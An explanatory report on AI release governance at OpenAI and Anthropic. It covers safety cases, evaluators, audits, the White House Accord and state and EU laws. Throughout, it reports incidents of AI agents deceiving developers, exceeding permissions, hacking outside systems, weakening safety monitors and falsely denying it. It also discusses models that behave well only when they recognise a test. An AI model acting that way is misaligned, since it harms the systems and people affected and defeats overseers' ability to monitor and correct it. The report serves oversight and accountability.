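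3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

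OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without its participation. The framework denies the group the ability to "filibuster" and asks it to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Only the board or its safety committee, which has legal authority to halt a release, can overrule management.

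There is also a dispute about who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the testers now report to people with launch deadlines, the advisory group could be getting weaker evidence even though its formal powers have not changed.

Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, was the hardest case the process had faced. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On September 1, after more tests, it concluded that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person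 guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra later that month, with stronger safeguards. Its framework allowed this, since a Critical model can go ahead once its safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI had not defined the safeguards for that level in the 2025 framework, so it had to decide what "good enough" meant while it had a nearly finished model to sell.

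On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had, among other things, invented false identities to deceive software developers. Nobody was harmed, but the findings show that a model can pass a company's release gate and still have serious problems that an outside tester can find within weeks.

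### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's staff experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors and trustees therefore normally learn of the decision after management has made it.

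This partly settles Stokel-Walker's question of who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The policy names two people but does not specify what happens if they disagree. It does not give the Responsible Scaling Officer a fixed term or protection from dismissal. The officer also reviews major contracts and interprets the policy, so an officer who gave in to commercial pressure could weaken the rules without changing their text.

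Management needs explicit approval of the Risk Report from both the board and the trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This is the trust's only direct veto in the release process, and it covers the argument a company in a race is most likely to misuse.

But management drafts the report, so it could avoid the veto by arguing that the model's risk is low in absolute terms, or that comparisons with rivals played only a minor part. If the trustees doubted this, they could request an outside review.

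The schedule also weakens the internal gate. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in March and finishes a much stronger model in April, which staff start using at once. In late May, the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed. It has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis, so outsiders might not read about the danger until late June, even though staff have been using the model since April.

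The next full Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable. Managers may be more careful if they know that the report could embarrass them for carelessness, but the report will come too late to prevent harm in April.

### Safety cases

To establish that a model is safe, someone has to explain why its test results would hold in real use. A safety case does this by starting with a claim about a particular use, dividing it into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. It also lists the assumptions the argument depends on. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step instead of arguing about a general impression.

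OpenAI's Safeguards Report has much of this structure. Suppose the main claim is that thousands of employees can use a new model as a coding agent without it causing a disaster on its own initiative. The framework suggests five supporting claims, which amount to four kinds of argument:

- **It can't.** The model lacks the ability to carry out a long, harmful plan without help. Tests of autonomy would support this.
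- **It won't.** The model has good values, or reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. Testers would try to provoke deception or disobedience, and staff would check records of past use.
- **Someone would stop it.** Monitors catch harmful actions in time. Testers could play the part of a hostile agent, or train one, and measure how often the monitors miss it.
- **It can't get out.** The model has no internet connection, passwords or other means of doing harm. Testers would attack the barriers and check whether the model can get past simpler versions of them.

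OpenAI requires at least one such argument for every plausible known route to severe harm. Relying on several is safer, provided they do not fail for the same reason. For example, a model that is good enough at hacking to disable its monitor and escape its restricted environment defeats two of these arguments at once.

The first argument is also becoming unavailable, since a company that has rated a model Critical for cyberattacks can hardly argue that the model is incapable of carrying one out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, requires a written justification for any risk the company accepts, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. This is useful because a justification that was sound for a weak model can fail after an upgrade or a change in the model's permissions.

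### When a model recognizes a test

Evidence that a model won't misbehave is only as reliable as the tests that produced it. A model that can distinguish tests from real work may behave well only during the tests.

Suppose a model would break a rule in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and always follows the rule in those. Testers would then see it break the rule in 1% of tests (20% × 5%), a fifth of the true rate.

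Running more tests does not solve the problem if the model can recognize them. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. But if the model recognized 80% of them as tests, only 60 were informative (the testers usually don't know which), and the limit rises to 3/60, or 5%.

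Researchers have seen this effect in experiments. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

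Bad results are also harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation when it attacked, so a defender could argue that it was playing along. Robert Kirk, who leads the AI Security Institute's alignment testing, still found the behavior concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

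Under OpenAI's framework, testers who suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming should either find a method that overcomes this or use a high estimate of its true ability. Assuming the worst works better for capabilities than for behavior. A company can treat every new model as a skilled hacker and add protections, but if it assumes that every model is deceptive, it has to rely on monitoring and isolation alone. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, a deceptive model could tamper with the evidence.

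### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their own software. On June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

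Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this strength. Anthropic probably lost sales as a result, though the restricted program also brought it publicity and contact with large organizations. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding them. So the danger Anthropic gave as its reason for restricting the model was at least partly real.

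Anthropic's published policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company's leaders to hold back the model. They deserve credit for doing so, but without a threshold they could also have released it in April.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. It was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

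Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task. The last two faults are worse together, because a model that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did is hard to correct.

OpenAI's framework assigned the decision to Sam Altman or someone he had designated. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", without naming any individual or mentioning the board's safety committee. The case therefore shows that OpenAI's management was willing to stop a release, but not that anyone else could have forced it to.

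OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 rather than postponing it, but said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November 17, when Epoch AI compared it with Anthropic's best model. Even if OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 on October 1, customers waited no more than about seven weeks for a replacement.

The decision still hurt OpenAI. The company announced it a day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the decision came during a wider push in the industry to slow down. The decision was probably easier because rivals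 were under pressure too.

#### What outside experts said

Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but objected to how the company had made it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it. He added that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. A better score on the same tests would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had removed GPT-6.2's faults.

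Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. He also pointed out that testing agents one at a time may not predict how they behave in groups. But OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought governments should set enforceable limits, and was less interested in slowing AI development.

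Jackson objects that no private company should make such decisions, even if it gets one right. A rival could take advantage of OpenAI's delay. One commenter replied that only the company that made the model can decide not to release it. That is true of a voluntary delay, but a regulator could also have the power to refuse a release, as regulators can with new medicines.

### Two earlier releases under pressure

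OpenAI handled GPT-4o differently in 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date in May. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published the model's full safety documentation three months after the launch.

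GPT-4o was far weaker than Astra, so a week of testing may have been enough to rule out a catastrophe. The problem was that the launch date determined how long the tests could take. In 2026, the test results changed the launch plan.

Another weakness is that a company can release a model before publishing an account of its safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety, but had not yet published a card because the release was "experimental". The first card, published in April, was short and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

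Because the model card was late, outsiders could not check the tests while people were already using the model, though the tests themselves may have been timely and sound. If a company can postpone its duties by calling a public release an experiment, when those duties apply depends more on the label than on how many people are exposed to the risk.

### Incidents before release

A model can do significant harm before customers have it, so a gate at public release can come too late. AI agents showed this several times in 2026. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models. In June, one of OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian government portal holding medical data, and the company was slow to report it. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

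Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. But the safeguards for testing and internal use had failed, so even a perfect review before public release would not have prevented these actions.

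The release process can add to the danger. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give good tools to a version that rarely refuses. They are then running a system capable of attacks on the company's own computers before anyone has approved the model for use. The test environment must therefore be effectively isolated before the tests begin.

Stopping such incidents requires binding approval before a model is used internally, and probably before it is trained too. Before a model ran with access to tools, someone would need evidence that it could not reach outside systems, that a monitor would detect any attempt, and that staff could shut it down quickly. If the evidence was unclear, the model would stay disconnected.

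#### What the companies changed

OpenAI made its first changes in August 2026. It tightened its isolated test environments, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because that overhead is continuing, managers will be tempted to cut the monitoring once the incidents are no longer in the news.

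In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the most direct route to outside systems but makes the tests less realistic. An agent that finds only a simulated internet has one more clue that it is in a test, so better containment can weaken evidence about the model's behavior.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system to track and stop AI workloads. Nine days later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, which correspond closely to the three gates. Models now train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*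 (2026).

Those 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so a fast shutdown depends on a monitor that detects the problem. In October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

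## Checks on the company's own account: auditors, outside evaluators and the law

The public learns about these incidents mostly from the companies responsible for them, and those companies' directors usually rely on what management tells them. In other risky industries, people who had no part in a decision check the decision-makers' account of it, first inside the company and then outside.

### The three lines

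*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The teams that make and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks. A separate risk function gives those teams expert help, monitors them and challenges their decisions. Internal audit tests whether the controls work, and it reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

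At a bank, traders take risks, a risk department sets their limits, and internal auditors check whether the department measures the risks correctly. At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model would be responsible for its risks. A safety team would test the model and recommend safeguards. Auditors would check whether the safety team had run the right tests, interpreted the results fairly and followed the company's frontier safety policy.

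The board needs reports from both the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit. The chief risk officer might tell the directors that a model poses little risk. The head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that judgment, for instance by pointing out a flaw in the method behind it. Otherwise the directors hear mainly what executives choose to tell them, as the old OpenAI board complained.

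OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fit best in the risk function, because they help management make decisions. Anthropic also promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy. But the policy doesn't specify who conducts the review or require the results to go to the board, so the review doesn't qualify as internal audit in Schuett's sense.

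### The case for internal audit

When Schuett wrote the article, none of the leading developers appeared to have an internal audit function, though one could have existed without the public knowing. Schuett's main argument is that somebody needs to look for weak safety practices on purpose, because otherwise some of them will go unnoticed. Tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead in several ways, and auditors could respond to each:

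- **Nobody runs the test.** Auditors could compare the company's tests with those of other developers and look for gaps.
- **Laboratory results don't carry over to real use.** Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show decision-makers how much the tests are worth.
- **The testers helped build the model.** They may play down a bad result without meaning to. Auditors could sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge a convenient interpretation.
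- **The tests measure only behavior.** A deceptive model could pass them, so auditors with enough expertise could test for deception directly.

Auditors could also hire outsiders to try to break into the company's systems. They could check whether staff, who have a strong incentive to avoid an expensive pause, were treating a commitment to pause as a formality. Auditors who attend meetings and read internal documents would be more likely to notice this than directors who see only the final report.

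On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An audit team could have taken those warnings to the directors without the executives' permission, though the directors would still have had to act on them.

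One of the three limits Schuett admits is that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed it by further weeks or months. He replies that haste can be expensive too, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That reply is weaker when the danger falls mainly on other people than when a fault would embarrass the company.

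Executives can also undermine the auditors' independence through informal influence, even if the auditors formally report to the board. This is one reason Schuett wants outside auditors as well. The last limit is that few candidates understand both auditing and advanced AI.

Research in other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But that may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditors. Fraud is also easier to recognize than a model that hides what it can do. Schuett still concludes that developers should set up internal audit as an "obvious first step", and that governments will eventually have to regulate because companies should not judge their own work.

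### Why reviewers need separate evidence

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all read the same report. Suppose three reviewers examine every model, any of them can block it, and each misses 20% of the dangerous ones. If they use separate evidence and make unrelated mistakes, all three miss a dangerous model only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

Suppose all three reviewers rely on one test report, and the report fails to reveal the danger in 15% of dangerous models. The reviewers approve all of those models. In the other 85%, each reviewer still has a 20% chance of overlooking the danger, so all three miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Together they approve 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.008), or about 15.7%, of dangerous models. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, they would let through about 157, compared with 8 if the report always revealed the danger.

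A fourth reviewer reading the same report would lower the figure only to 15.1%. A second test would help much more. If it also missed 15% of dangerous models, but for unrelated reasons, only 2.25% would get past both tests. The original three reviewers, reading both reports, would then let through about 3% of dangerous models. But a model that recognizes tests might pass both, and the second test would then add little.

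More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three independently objects to 10% of safe models, and any objection delays a release, together they will delay 27% of safe models (1 − 0.9³). A developer with a limited oversight budget should therefore usually pay for new evidence before adding another reviewer.

Schuett recommends that outside evaluators share their methods and results with each other, because directors who receive many unconnected reports can suffer "assurance fatigue". Sharing saves effort and exposes gaps, but it may also lead evaluators to make the same mistakes if it happens before they have done their own tests.

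### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to adopt something close to the three lines, along with an outside audit. On September 29, 2026, their leaders and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and chief executives signed for the other five.

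The text is about a page long and is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of it. The table compares the text's four layers with what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public.

| What the accord asks for | Public evidence at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' dangerous capabilities and alignment, during training and deployment | Both had such controls before the accord, and both have disclosed serious failures |
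| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and staff fix any problems | Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of its safety policy, without specifying who does them |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | METR works inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreements with four evaluators |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from the control teams and all the auditors | OpenAI has a safety committee. Anthropic's policy sends Risk Reports to its whole board and its trust, and provides for no such committee |

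The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Zuckerberg said boards would review auditors' reports independently, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That would give directors a source of information other than management. But the internal team in the second layer need not be independent of management, so a company could staff it with people who report to the executive in charge of the controls.

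Most of this evidence does not show that the accord changed anything. The companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Amodei notes that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before the signing. OpenAI announced its own evaluators about six weeks after the signing, but by then it also had to answer for a series of embarrassing incidents. Neither xAI nor Nvidia is known to have allowed a comparable outside assessment.

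No company faces a penalty for breaking the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The four layers contain no deadlines and do not require companies to publish what their auditors find, so a signatory could ignore an auditor without the public finding out. The accord allows that Congress or regulators might one day turn its measures into law. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

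*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks already under way among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a stronger form of self-regulation, a standards body that would test advanced models before their release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority belongs to the industry, but it can fine or expel its members, and a government agency supervises it.

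### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

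| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Similar to an employee's | Embedded, within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

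Anthropic's arrangement should be better at finding problems that nobody expected. An evaluator who can move around the company almost like an employee can follow a surprising document to the team that wrote it, without first asking permission as an evaluator with an agreed scope might have to. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so a great deal depends on METR.

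OpenAI's arrangement offers more kinds of evidence. A test of a model's behavior and a study of its internal workings are less likely to fail for the same reason than two tests of behavior. OpenAI's right to request delays in publication is a weakness, because a warning that appears a month after a release can no longer affect the decision to release. Evaluators can refuse these requests, but one that hopes to keep its access may find that hard.

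METR is also working at both companies, so it can compare them, which neither company's own auditors could do. But a blind spot in METR's methods could affect what the public learns about both.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners belong to a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR has no such power and works at Anthropic by invitation. Neither company's evaluators can block a model's release. They can tell the public or the board that something is wrong, but someone else has to act on it.

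Before these agreements, METR had already had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). No company could have covered all four in its own report. The Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

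### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy sets rules for a full external review of a Risk Report. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and with the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, its reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there either. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The company proposes the reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

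Reviewers receive nearly the whole report, since Anthropic may withhold only what it has to in order to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and say where they disagree with it. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version fairly balance Anthropic's interests and the public's. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

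The weakness of these reviews is that they usually come after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the directors and trustees see the report, but does not yet require this.

About once a year, Anthropic will commission a separate outside review, limited to whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could find that the company published a report late, but not that the report reached the wrong conclusion.

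In its first review of this kind, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February report on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its model. METR thought the results were little use as evidence of overall risk because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging these effects.

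METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself as unpublished, and adds that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave them out of the report.

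### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

METR followed this with a much closer look, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

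METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

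METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

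The news coverage left out some of these qualifications. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

#### How the August report understated the pace

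Anthropic's public August Risk Report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2 and said this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

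Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the pace as roughly double than as below double. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also used a figure of two. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, when its own experts thought it might have crossed it.

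METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but disagreed about how close the company was to its early warning. METR published its review on November 5, more than two months after the August report, and until then it had not publicly corrected Anthropic's account.

#### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what it leaves out. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

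That could be a good reason, since details of how AI speeds up research would be useful to a careless rival. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular one served. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, readers might have assumed that the findings rested only on the public evidence.

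Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government body with access to the full version could check that judgment without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

Even the redacted version was useful. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text. The day after the redacted version came out, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) used it to argue that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had. Outside scrutiny may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had its own data and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

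METR's work is the best evidence so far that an outside evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR said publicly that an official report had understated something important. The findings may have hurt the company less than the timing suggests, since some investors would have welcomed news that it was improving its models so quickly.

### What the law enforces

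Two American states and the European Union now have laws that can penalize a developer for breaking some of its safety duties.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; disclose risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
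| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect models from theft | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

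California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic complies through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce promises that appear only in that policy, such as the one to seek outside reviews.

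SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this duty may be narrow. To show that the sentence about "a factor of 2" violated it, the state would have to prove that the pace of Anthropic's research was a matter of catastrophic risk and that the sentence misled people about it. The law also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and Anthropic could point to a central estimate below two.

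Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later brought it closer to California's law. New York's law sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Both states mostly require developers to disclose how they use outside auditors, and neither requires them to hire one.

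The European law goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks they find, regardless of the developers' own policies. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which normally calls for independent evaluation of new models. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though it joined the White House Accord a year later.

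European fines can also be much larger. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of its revenue. A delayed release would cost the developer far more than that, so California's law probably works mainly through publicity and the threat of investigation.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, Europe's strictest duties would not apply during testing, when several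 of these incidents happened.

### The Medicare breach as a test of incident reporting

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

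At least 63 days passed between the breach and the notice, counting from the last day of June to the first day of September. That is four times California's usual deadline and 21 times New York's. These deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to think one has happened, so some of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew. That part would be a failure of monitoring rather than reporting, though the result is the same for the people whose data the portal held.

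The deadlines may not have applied at all. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
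- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach, in which an AI agent broke into a foreign government's health records, did not clearly trigger the incident rule in America's leading AI safety law. The breach caused no known injury and did not involve stolen weights, so it would count as an incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

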